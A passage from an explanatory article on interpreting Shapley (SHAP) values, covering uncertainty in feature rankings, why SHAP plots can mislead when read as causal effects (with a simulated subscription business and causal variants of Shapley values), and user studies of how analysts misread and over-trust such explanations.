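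Where the intervals do apply, they account for the sampling error in one feature's global importance. They don't apply to the SHAP values of a particular fitted model or a single customer, and they don't show whether the feature raises or lowers the outcome. A claim that complaints matter more than price would need an interval for the difference in their importance.

Caraker and colleagues propose a test for a different kind of uncertainty, the variation between models trained with different seeds. They train several such models and divide the average difference in importance between two features by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they treat the order of the features as unstable. If all the models use the same data, the test doesn't measure how the order might change with a new sample of customers. Even a clear result applies only to the average over models. Suppose the average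 difference is half the standard deviation of the differences across models. With 25 models, the test statistic is 0.5 × √25 = 2.5, which passes. But if the differences are normally distributed, about 31% of individual models would rank the two features in the opposite order.

### What an association claim needs

A researcher who wants to make a claim about customers first needs a model that predicts well on new data, since a model that has missed the relationship can't reveal it. The researcher also has to say which association the claim is about. Wang and colleagues simulate app downloads with a formula in which technical savviness has a coefficient of 1.2 and concern about privacy has a coefficient of −2.0. All features are standardised, and the correlation between these two is about 0.63. Among users with the same level of concern, the savvier ones are more likely to download the app.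 But in a regression on savviness alone, its coefficient would be 1.2 − 2.0 × 0.63 = −0.06, which is practically zero. Both results are correct, and "savviness is associated with downloads" could refer to either.

The next step is to refit the model with different seeds, model types and resampled data. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, SHAP's strength score had a correlation of 0.79 with agreement between the importance rankings of the ten best models, but only 0.09 with agreement between their predictions. Comparing rankings is therefore a useful check on the order of the features, but less useful for the direction of their effects, where the correlation was 0.33. If two features keep changing places in the rankings, it is better to report them as a group. For visits and minutes in the app, the data determine the combined coefficient of 2 well, but not how it is divided between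 the two features.

Finally, researchers should report a confidence interval for the quantity they make a claim about. A regression coefficient is often easier to estimate and explain than a mean absolute Shapley value. Whitehouse and colleagues point to existing intervals for Shapley shares of R², which measure a feature's contribution to predictive accuracy. Researchers who use SHAP to choose which association to test should test it on data not used to make that choice.

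Wang and colleagues likewise recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study in which researchers used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurants' survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. The second step was necessary because even a precisely estimated association can be due to confounding, where a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome.

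## Reading a value as a causal effect: customers who report bugs

A company that has found a reliable association between complaints and cancellations will usually want to act on it. To do so, it needs to know a causal effect, which is how much the real outcome changes when someone alters something in the world. Shapley values don't measure this, even if the model is accurate and the association is real.

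*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues, demonstrates the problem with a simulated subscription business. The article is part of SHAP's documentation. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of every feature and can compare it with the SHAP plots.

### Three misleading features at the top of the chart

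The simulation generates 10,000 customers, some of whom renew their subscription. The company records eight features of each customer: the discount, the advertising money spent on the customer, monthly usage, the time since the last upgrade, the number of reported bugs, sales calls, interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. The company doesn't observe two other variables that influence the data: how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer encountered.

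Dillon and colleagues used XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, to predict renewal from the eight observed features. Discount, advertising and reported bugs had the highest global importance. For five of the features, the table compares a causal reading of the dependence plot with the true causal effect.

| Feature | Causal reading of the plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lowers renewal | Raises it slightly |
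| Advertising | Raises renewal | None |
| Reported bugs | Raise renewal | None |
| Sales calls | Raise renewal a little | Raise it more |
| Economy | Raises renewal | Raises it by a similar amount |

A manager who read the plots this way would cut discounts, spend more on advertising and, by the same reasoning, try to increase the number of bugs. Someone would presumably see that the conclusion about bugs is wrong. But as Dillon and colleagues point out, nothing about the advertising result looks wrong, and the company might notice the mistake only after it had spent the money.

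The model is still good for forecasting. Customers who report more bugs do renew more often, so a finance team estimating next year's revenue should use this pattern, whatever its cause.

### A hidden common cause

Need for the product is the main confounder in this simulation because it influences both renewal and three of the observed features (the discount, reported bugs and monthly usage). In the simulation code, one extra unit of need (about one standard deviation) adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal. The sales team offers larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, so customers one unit below zero on the need scale get 31% off on average, while those one unit above get 19%. Customers with high need also report about 73% of the bugs they encounter, compared with 27% for customers with low need.

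A large discount is therefore a sign of low need, and a bug report is a sign of high need. The model has no direct information about need, so its predictions depend on these signs. Ten extra percentage points of discount cause the log-odds of renewal to rise by 0.035. But customers with that extra discount also tend to have a need about 0.66 units lower, which reduces the log-odds by about 0.83, more than twenty times as much. This rough calculation ignores the other features, which contain a little information about need. Encountering a bug lowers the log-odds by 0.0175, and reporting it has no effect.

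A smaller example with a yes-or-no discount shows how the sign reverses. Suppose half of the customers have a high need and half have a low need. Without a discount, 80% of the high-need customers and 40% of the low-need customers renew. A discount raises both rates by 5 percentage points. The sales team gives a discount to 20% of the high-need customers and 80% of the low-need customers.

| Customers | Share with a high need | Renewal rate |
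|---|---|---|
| With a discount | 20% | 53% |
| Without a discount | 80% | 72% |

A model whose only feature is the discount correctly predicts 53% for customers with a discount and 72% for those without, and its average prediction is 62.5%. For a customer with a discount, the discount has a Shapley value of 53 − 62.5 = −9.5 points. If the company measured need and included it in the model, the discount's value under the marginal rule would be +2.5 points. This is half of the true effect, because half of the reference customers also have a discount. The conditional rule wouldn't correct the discount's value in the first model, since it can only use relationships among the recorded features.

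### Double machine learning

Advertising is easier to correct, because the company has measured its confounders. The company spends more on customers who use the product a lot or have upgraded recently, and both groups renew more often anyway. Advertising spending therefore combines information about two real causes of renewal in one number. XGBoost favours simple models, so if one feature predicts about as well as several, it tends to use that one. It can therefore rely on advertising spending even though advertising has no effect on renewal.

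Dillon and colleagues estimate the effect with double machine learning, a method that removes the part of the association that other features can explain. Let D be the advertising spending, Y the renewal and W the other seven observed features. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict D from W, and subtract its prediction from the actual spending. The remainder is D̃.
2. Train a second model to predict Y from W, and subtract its prediction from the actual outcome. The remainder is Ỹ.
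3. Regress Ỹ on D̃. The slope is the estimated effect.

If advertising caused renewals, customers who saw more of it than their usage and other features predicted should also have renewed more often than predicted. They didn't, and the estimate was compatible with no effect (p = 0.85).

A p-value like this can't show that the effect is close to zero, because a very imprecise estimate would also produce it. The estimate here may be very imprecise because the adjustment removes most of the variation in spending. For customers without a recent upgrade, spending is always between 90% and 99% of their usage. If the first step predicted spending as well as possible, only the random variation in that percentage would remain, and even with 10,000 customers the standard error would be about 30 percentage points of renewal per unit of spending. The 99.9% confidence interval that Dillon and colleagues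 plot around their estimate is therefore more informative than the p-value.

The same three steps can't correct the estimate for discounts if need is hidden. In the smaller example, suppose the company has measured need. The predictions for customers with a high need are a 20% chance of a discount and a renewal rate of 81%. Counting a discount as 1, those who get one exceed the predicted chance by 0.8. Their renewal rate is 4 points above the prediction, so the slope is 4 / 0.8 = 5 points, which is the true effect. The slope is the same for customers with a low need. If need is hidden, the best available predictions are a 50% chance of a discount and a renewal rate of 62.5%. Customers with a discount then exceed the predicted chance by 0.5, but their renewal rate is 9.5 points below the prediction, so the slope is −19 points.

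In the full simulation, Dillon and colleagues adjusted for all seven other observed features and still got a large negative estimate for the discount. The method works only if the data include every important confounder, and the data alone can't show whether they do.

### Effects that pass through other features

Sales calls have the opposite problem. Every sales call is also an interaction with the customer, and interactions raise renewal. When the model contains both features, they share the credit, so the plot for sales calls understates how much another call would raise renewal.

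In the simulation code, an extra sales call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through the additional interaction and 0.126 by making the customer feel a greater need for the product, or about 0.27 in total. A company that wants to know whether calls are worthwhile needs this total, and adjusting for interactions would remove part of it. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its Shapley values agreed better with the true effect.

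So an analyst should adjust for usage when studying advertising, but not for interactions when studying sales calls. Both pairs of features are strongly correlated, so the analyst can tell the cases apart only by knowing that usage leads to advertising while calls lead to interactions. Dillon and colleagues suggest adjusting when unsure, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or divide real effects, while too little tends to make nonexistent effects appear real.

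This rule of thumb has exceptions, and their own simulation contains one. Heavy users encounter more bugs, and customers with a high need report more of the bugs they encounter. Among customers with the same number of reports, heavy users therefore probably have a lower need than we would otherwise expect. Adjusting for reported bugs distorts the relationship between usage and need, which in turn distorts the estimated effect of usage on renewal.

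### Why the economy came out right

The plot for the economy is close to the true effect because the simulation draws the state of the economy at random, independently of everything else about the customer. No other feature can receive credit for the economy's effect, and no hidden variable influences both the economy and renewal.

SHAP's bar chart can show which features carry overlapping information about the outcome, and it correctly shows the economy as separate from the rest. But discount and reported bugs also look fairly independent of the other measured features, even though both are linked to need. The chart can't show that problem because need isn't in the recorded data. The company would have to learn about the link from the people who decide on discounts.

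Real features are rarely as independent as the simulated economy, but a company can create this independence with an experiment. If it assigned discounts at random, need could no longer influence who gets one, and a simple comparison of renewal rates would give the average effect. Where this is impossible, Dillon and colleagues mention methods that exploit partial randomness:

- Instrumental variables use a random nudge, such as an email that encourages some customers to try a new feature.
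- Difference-in-differences compares groups that receive a change at different times.
- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as a monthly revenue of $5,000.

### Rank and position in the causal graph

Ma and Tourani show that direct causes can rank below other features. In their network, the noisy sum of three causes ranks first, although it is neither a cause nor an effect of the target. In their second example, an indirect cause has a higher value than the two direct causes combined.

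They also prove that the marginal contributions contain information about the causal graph that is lost when they are averaged into a Shapley value. Suppose the value function measures the accuracy of the best possible model for each coalition, and every statistical independence in the data follows from the graph. Then a feature is a direct cause or a direct effect of the target exactly when it adds something to every coalition. The noisy sum adds nothing once all three causes are known, which is enough to rule out a direct link to the target. Its Shapley value of 0.255 does not show this. However, even the full set of marginal contributions cannot distinguish direct causes from direct effects.

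### Adding a causal graph to the Shapley formula

Two variants of the method use causal knowledge. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop the symmetry axiom and average only over certain orders of the features, usually those in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for all the information it carries about its effects, while each effect gets credit only for what it adds. This variant fills in absent features with the conditional rule.

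Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where "do" means setting the features in S by intervention. Janzing and colleagues used the same expression for interventions on the model's inputs, and it reduced to the marginal rule. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the real world. If we set the season to winter, the temperature changes too.

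The earlier model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, with inputs that agree in 90% of cases, shows the difference. The marginal rule gave x₁ and x₂ values of 0.5 and 0, and the conditional rule gave 0.3 and 0.2, whatever the reason for the correlation. For the two variants, the reason matters:

| Assumed reason for the correlation | Asymmetric values of x₁ and x₂ | Causal Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ |
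|---|---|---|
| x₂ influences x₁ | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| x₁ influences x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| A hidden factor influences both | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 |

In the first row, the asymmetric method always adds x₂ first. This raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, and x₁ adds the last 0.1. The third row shows an advantage of causal Shapley values. If a hidden factor causes the correlation, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, so x₂ should get no credit. The asymmetric method treats this case the same as mutual influence.

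Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric Shapley values to a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, in the feature orderings. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses directly. Frye and colleagues attributed about 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy to sex.

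Reversing the order answers a different question, such as whether gender affects university admissions in ways that the choice of department doesn't explain. Frye and colleagues simulated admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women got a place, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. When they added the department before gender, gender had a value of about zero. In a second dataset, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and gender then had a clearly nonzero value. An auditor could use this to test for discrimination, provided that it is fair for admission to depend on the department.

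Heskes and colleagues use a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., as their example. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December, both with a temperature of about 13 °C. The marginal rule explains the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values give most of the credit to the season. Causal Shapley values divide the credit between season and temperature and give a different explanation for each day.

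Heskes and colleagues criticise asymmetric values because they change with the assumed order even when one feature has no influence on the other. In the two-coin model, the ordinary values of a and b are 4.25 and 3.25. If an analyst assumes that a comes before b, the asymmetric values are 3.5 and 4, so the ranking reverses even though the coins are independent.

Both variants need causal information from the analyst. The software described in *shapr* (2025) requires a full or partial causal ordering of the features for either method. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of features have a hidden common cause. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel the benefits, and they recommend that a domain expert check them. Bucur's lecture slides, *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, cite a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions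 that considered three plausible graphs, which at least shows how much the explanation depends on the choice of graph.

### Why a correct graph is not enough

Despite their name, causal Shapley values are effects on the model's prediction, not on the real outcome. Their formula contains the model's output f(X) but not the real outcome. Heskes and colleagues define them this way, but their closing discussion also refers to a feature's total effect "on the target", which readers could take to mean the real outcome.

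Suppose an analyst calculates causal Shapley values for the subscription business's XGBoost model and uses the true graph. Setting the discount doesn't change any other recorded feature, because only the hidden need links them, so the discount's value reflects only the model's own response to it, which is negative on the whole. Large discounts would therefore still tend to get negative values, and advertising would still get credit for renewals it doesn't cause.

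The model's output can be used in place of the real outcome under stronger conditions. No hidden variable may influence both the features and the outcome, the outcome may not influence the features, and the model must have learned the expected outcome correctly for every relevant combination of features. Then E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] equals the expected real outcome after the same intervention, and the Shapley value is an average of real effects over all the coalitions the feature could join. But under these conditions, the analyst can also estimate the effect of a specific intervention directly.

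An analyst can also apply the Shapley formula to a quantity that is already causal. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) divides the confounding bias of a treatment comparison among the measured features. This bias is the observed difference between treated and untreated cases minus the true effect. A coalition is the set of features that the analyst adjusts for, and its value is the negative of the average bias that remains.

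In the smaller discount example, the observed difference is −19 points and the true effect is +5, so the bias is −24 points. If need is measured, it receives all −24 points, because adjusting for it removes the bias completely. If an analyst instead applied SHAP to a model that estimates the discount's effect for each customer, need would have a Shapley value of zero, because the effect is 5 points for everyone. Brockschmidt and colleagues warn that explaining differences in the effect can miss confounders in this way. Their own method assumes that the measured features include all the confounders, so it can't detect a hidden one either.

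### Causal language in medical studies

The share of misuse that Wang and colleagues found in business research doesn't measure how common the causal reading is, because it also includes papers that claimed only an association. In individual medical studies, researchers easily slip into causal wording, even when they know the limits of the method.

In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained models on US health records to predict four conditions up to three years ahead. One of the top predictors of a heart attack was a fall-risk assessment. They suggest the model may have used it as a sign of old age and frailty, and state that SHAP values can't reveal the causes of the outcome. Cancelling these assessments would not prevent heart attacks. But the same article describes a SHAP value as the change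 in the prediction when an item is removed from the medical record, which is the deletion misreading.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted whether a cycle of fertility treatment would lead to a live birth, using 7,773 cycles from one hospital in China. The woman's age had the highest global importance (0.494), followed by embryo quality (0.451). Under the heading "Interpretability versus causality", they explain that these values describe associations within the model, and that a high value is not evidence that changing the feature would change the chance of a birth.

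The warning is necessary because both values would be misleading if read as causal effects. Younger women tend to have better embryos, so part of the influence of age probably passes through embryo quality, just as part of the effect of sales calls passes through interactions. "Embryo quality" combines the quality and number of embryos transferred. The highest grade means two good embryos, and the middle grade means one. The average Shapley value rises from 0.24 for the middle grade to 0.42 for the highest, but this difference doesn't measure how much a second embryo would improve a particular woman's chances. The number of embryos is a separate feature in the model and is assigned some of the credit, and doctors don't choose the number at random.

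Even Fu and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that age "exerts greater influence" on differences between individuals. A reader who skips the section on causality could easily take this as a causal claim.

In *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022) call Shapley values a well-established method for "quantifying causal effects". This would be wrong without further support, but they provide much of the support that the subscription plots lacked. Before the analysis, they drew a causal graph with ten groups of variables and 23 main causal paths. They used it to decide which variables to adjust for in each question, then fitted flexible models to the records of 9,504 patients, most of them children with cerebral palsy.

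One study found that each additional degree of twist in the shin bone turns the foot by about 0.6 degrees, and each additional degree in the thigh bone turns it by about 0.3. These figures are the slopes of dependence plots, which can be read as effects per degree because the relationships were nearly linear.

The causal part of the claim depends on the graph and the adjustment, while the Shapley values only summarise the fitted model. Schwartz and colleagues say that other common plots would give more or less the same answer. Their evidence for the graph is limited. The graph implies 496 testable statistical independencies, but they considered the tests reliable for only 50, and many of those hold by definition, because walking speed is step length times the number of steps per minute. They also acknowledge that the graph omits variables such as pain and socioeconomic status, and they did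 not calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change their conclusions.

A comparison with surgery provides better support. The foot turned about 0.7 degrees per degree of correction in patients who had only the shin bone rotated, and about 0.3 degrees in those who had only the thigh bone rotated, close to the estimates of 0.6 and 0.3. These patients were not a random sample, and surgeons chose who got which operation. But the comparison uses real changes within each patient, so stable differences between patients can't explain the agreement.

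"Causal effects" is therefore a reasonable description for the twist of the bones, as long as readers understand that it depends on the graph. The study includes no such check for its claims about mobility or self-esteem. The self-esteem analysis used only 839 patients, and many factors outside the graph could influence both how a child walks and how the child feels about it.

Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the values don't necessarily predict the result of treatment. After a thigh bone is corrected, a child may turn the pelvis inward by half the amount of the correction, which would cancel half of the expected improvement. Treatment may also change several variables at once, and these can interact. A surgeon who wants to know how far an operation will turn a child's foot should therefore look at the results of earlier operations on similar children rather than rely on the child's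 Shapley values alone.

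## What people conclude from Shapley explanations: studies of data scientists and analysts

The mathematics shows which misreadings of Shapley values are possible, but only experiments with users can show whether people make them and whether this worsens their decisions. Summaries of this research often merge three claims: that people misdescribe what the values mean, that seeing an explanation makes them trust a model more, and that explanations don't improve their decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can misdescribe a Shapley value and still decide well, and understanding one doesn't guarantee a better decision.

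### Planted faults in census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their everyday work. They then built such problems into a task using 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists got the data, the trained model, a printed tutorial and a tool for explaining predictions. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, whose component functions can be plotted directly.

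| Problem | Form it took in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours grouped into four bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
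| Too few examples | A request to improve the model after seeing 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The questions made the last two problems fairly obvious. For the first four, participants had to spot a fault in the data or the plots, and they did so only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

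The false ages made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38. One user of the additive model saw the jump, said they did not know why it was there, and still concluded that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with the plot, and reported the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so the agreement was no reason for confidence.

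### Misdescribing the scores

Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning, about half of whom saw SHAP plots and half the additive model's. They asked what the axes of each plot represented. These are the answers for the axis that shows the score:

| Plot | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
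| Single prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Dependence plot or component function | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Global importance | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

People who got it wrong often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. The percentages combine both tools, so they don't give an error rate for SHAP alone. Someone who only wrote "SHAP value" may also have understood more than that answer showed. But SHAP users did worse than users of the additive model on four multiple-choice questions about reading the plots. The survey didn't measure how many people confused a Shapley value with, say, a deletion effect or a what-if change.

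Plots that look easy to read may make this worse. Xuan, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from explanations they found easy to understand, such as feature importance. Participants' confidence was well calibrated on questions about what the explanation contained, but they were overconfident when they misinterpreted it.

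In a later experiment with a control group, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about Titanic passenger data and a model that predicts who survived. Participants given plots from SHAP or an additive model spent about a fifth as much time as those without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

One example question in the paper is which change would reverse the model's prediction that a 37-year-old first-class passenger would survive. Lowering the fare from about $52 to $10 reverses it, but raising the age to 70 does not, because the passenger is in first class. A reader who picks age because older passengers were generally less likely to survive has made the what-if mistake of assuming that a general pattern applies to this passenger. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute the poor results to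 "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

### Do the plots make people trust the model?

Half of the participants in the 2020 survey saw manipulated plots, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did not ignore the content altogether. But they found the explanations as reasonable as the other half did, and considered the model equally ready for use. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness as low.

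Many respondents came up with explanations that fit the plot. One suggested that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. Another, who saw a manipulated SHAP plot, thought its features made sense together. This resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes.

The survey can't show that SHAP plots cause over-trust, though it is often read as proof that they do. Everyone in it saw an explanation, and respondents might have been just as willing to use the model without one. In an exploratory analysis, people with more machine learning experience and those who read the plots more accurately gave lower readiness ratings.

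*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations with a control group, using participants recruited online. Feature importance scores did not significantly improve understanding or demonstrated trust (trust measured by what people do). Lists of important features may still cause over-trust, but these results make it harder to assume that they always do.

### Judging whether an alert is correct

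In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP helps people decide if a model is right, as a fraud analyst must when an alert arrives. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 were correct. They answered once after seeing the person's details and the model's confidence score, and again after seeing the SHAP values.

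Participants were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test showed that the true difference was probably smaller than five percentage points in either direction, which is stronger evidence than just failing to find an effect. In a separate round, SHAP also made no meaningful difference to the mental effort they reported.

A second experiment, with 57 participants who were mostly graduate students, used predictions of whether school pupils would pass mathematics. SHAP had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, but the estimate was imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer with SHAP ran from about half to 2.6 times the odds without it.

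The explanations did influence what people considered. For one pupil, 1 of 17 participants without SHAP mentioned the pupil's plan to go on to higher education, compared with 8 of 27 who saw the plan's Shapley value. In the first experiment, groups of students wrote that they took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, and adjusted the model's confidence when an explanation seemed odd. This can be a sensible way to check how the model reached its prediction, but a model can give weight to plausible features and still be wrong about a particular person.

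### An audit with 3,735 case reviews

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies of decisions. It tested eight versions of Shapley values against no explanation, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants. The five datasets covered maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud.

Participants saw the model's risk score and the case's data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute Shapley values, accompanied by short generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". For each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

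Of the 37 participants, 25 already knew Shapley values, but only five were professional fraud analysts. Depending on the dataset, only 10% to 38% reported knowing its subject. The study is therefore better evidence about technically trained people than about experts working in their own field.

The table shows odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from the control condition. For clarity, 1 is the average across explanations.

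| Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal rule | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal rule, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional rule | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Cases altered to get a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
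| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the versions reliably changed accuracy, but the margins of error are wide enough to include moderate effects. For the version with the highest accuracy, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If someone is right 80% of the time without an explanation, that means they would be right between 76% and 87% of the time with one.

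Confidence rose most with the average, the conditional rule and the altered cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a consistent increase. Under the marginal rule, which the SHAP software often applies, the ratio of 1.11 is compatible with no effect.

They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output too readily. Their evidence is that participants' confidence rose but their accuracy didn't. This is a reason for concern, but measuring reliance directly would require comparing how often people follow wrong scores with and without an explanation. Participants made many more errors when the model's score was far from the truth. They may have been following the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both the participants and the model.

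### Benchmark scores and usefulness

Researchers often use benchmarks that need no human participants to compare explanation methods. A deletion test removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. An insertion test adds them back and measures how quickly the model becomes confident again. Researchers also measure sparsity, which is how much an explanation concentrates credit on a few features, because they assume that short explanations are easier to understand.

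These scores poorly predicted which explanations participants found clear. The version that fills in zeros did best on the deletion test but had the lowest clarity rating. The version that uses cases with outputs in a chosen range did best on insertion and sparsity but had the second-lowest clarity rating. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared individual cases, they found that none of the benchmarks they examined was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

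The display may have contributed to the result for sparsity. It looked the same for every version and always showed four features, so participants saw four bars whether the rest of the credit was negligible or spread over dozens of other features. Restricting the reference cases to a chosen range of outputs is similar to comparing a refused applicant with accepted ones. This can be sensible, but the comparison is hard to follow if the chart doesn't mention it.

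The two versions that most raised participants' confidence, the conditional rule and the altered cases, often listed the wrong feature first. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. For most versions, the network agreed with a slower, more accurate calculation on the top feature 80% to 90% of the time, but it agreed only 63% of the time for the conditional rule and 53% for the altered cases.

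### Explanations written by language models

Many developers now use language models to turn SHAP values into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such texts help with decisions, but the readers were also language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, then made a total of 2,730 judgments with and without the explanations. The results are a reason to run the same tests on people, but they can't replace those tests.

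In each task below, the readers had the SHAP values in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prose.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
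| Recognise a forecast from false data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

(In the third task, the texts accompanied only the five examples.)

Only the last difference is statistically clear. The researchers had deliberately set the recent consumption figures too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The texts described the resulting SHAP values as if the data were correct, and the readers then missed more of the bad forecasts.

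Lukassen and colleagues also gave the readers explanations written for a different week, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having any text. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the presence of text alone raises confidence. But the increase is small, and for the wrong texts it narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first task in the table, adding prose to the SHAP values and accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence either.

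Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 participants seven explanation plots, two of them from SHAP, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the texts raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain was largest among people with the least experience with such plots.

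Participants rated their own understanding, and the main results include no test of whether they had understood anything correctly. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. The language model was instructed to present the plot as a decision aid and to mention any improvements in accuracy. In one text, participants read that a heatmap had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system even if they learned nothing from the plot.

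One experiment found that adding text to a plot raised people's trust, and another found that some Shapley explanations raised people's confidence in their own decisions. Neither measured whether a SHAP plot alone makes people trust a model more than they would without it.

### When explanations helped

Weerts and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which Shapley explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict a model's output. This doesn't conflict with their own result, because Shapley values contain information about what a model will predict but not about whether the prediction is true.

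*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) also tested how well people could predict a model's behaviour after seeing SHAP or LIME explanations. Participants did better when the examples included misclassified cases and counterfactuals, although the benefit was clearer for LIME. SHAP explanations were harder to understand for cases close to the boundary between two classes, where people often most need help.

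The inspectors made better decisions with explanations, but those explanations were heatmaps that marked suspicious areas on pictures of circuit boards. An inspector can look at a marked component and see whether it is faulty. There is no similar way to use the Shapley value for someone's income to check whether that person will repay a loan.

### Training, wording and added plots

A short tutorial doesn't seem to be enough. Participants in the 2020 study had one, and so did the 12 experts and 11 novices in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), who were observed as they explored the Titanic data with SHAP. One expert still couldn't tell whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told the sources apart. Because everyone received a tutorial, neither study can show how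 much it helped.

Novices and experts tended to make different mistakes. Novices tended to treat the plots as the truth, while experts often distrusted them and wrote their own code instead. Novices answered 80.9% of the final questions correctly and experts 74.2%, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups were about equally confident.

Letting people query a model by changing inputs and exploring the results is apparently not enough to prevent the what-if mistake if they don't know which query would answer their question. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues included two interactive tools of this kind, from Google and Microsoft, and expected them to encourage more careful thinking. Participants found them more tiring and harder to use, and their answers were still inaccurate.

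Counterfactual explanations may work better. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, only counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single one significantly improved both understanding and demonstrated trust. These answer a what-if question directly, so they replace Shapley values rather than help people read them.

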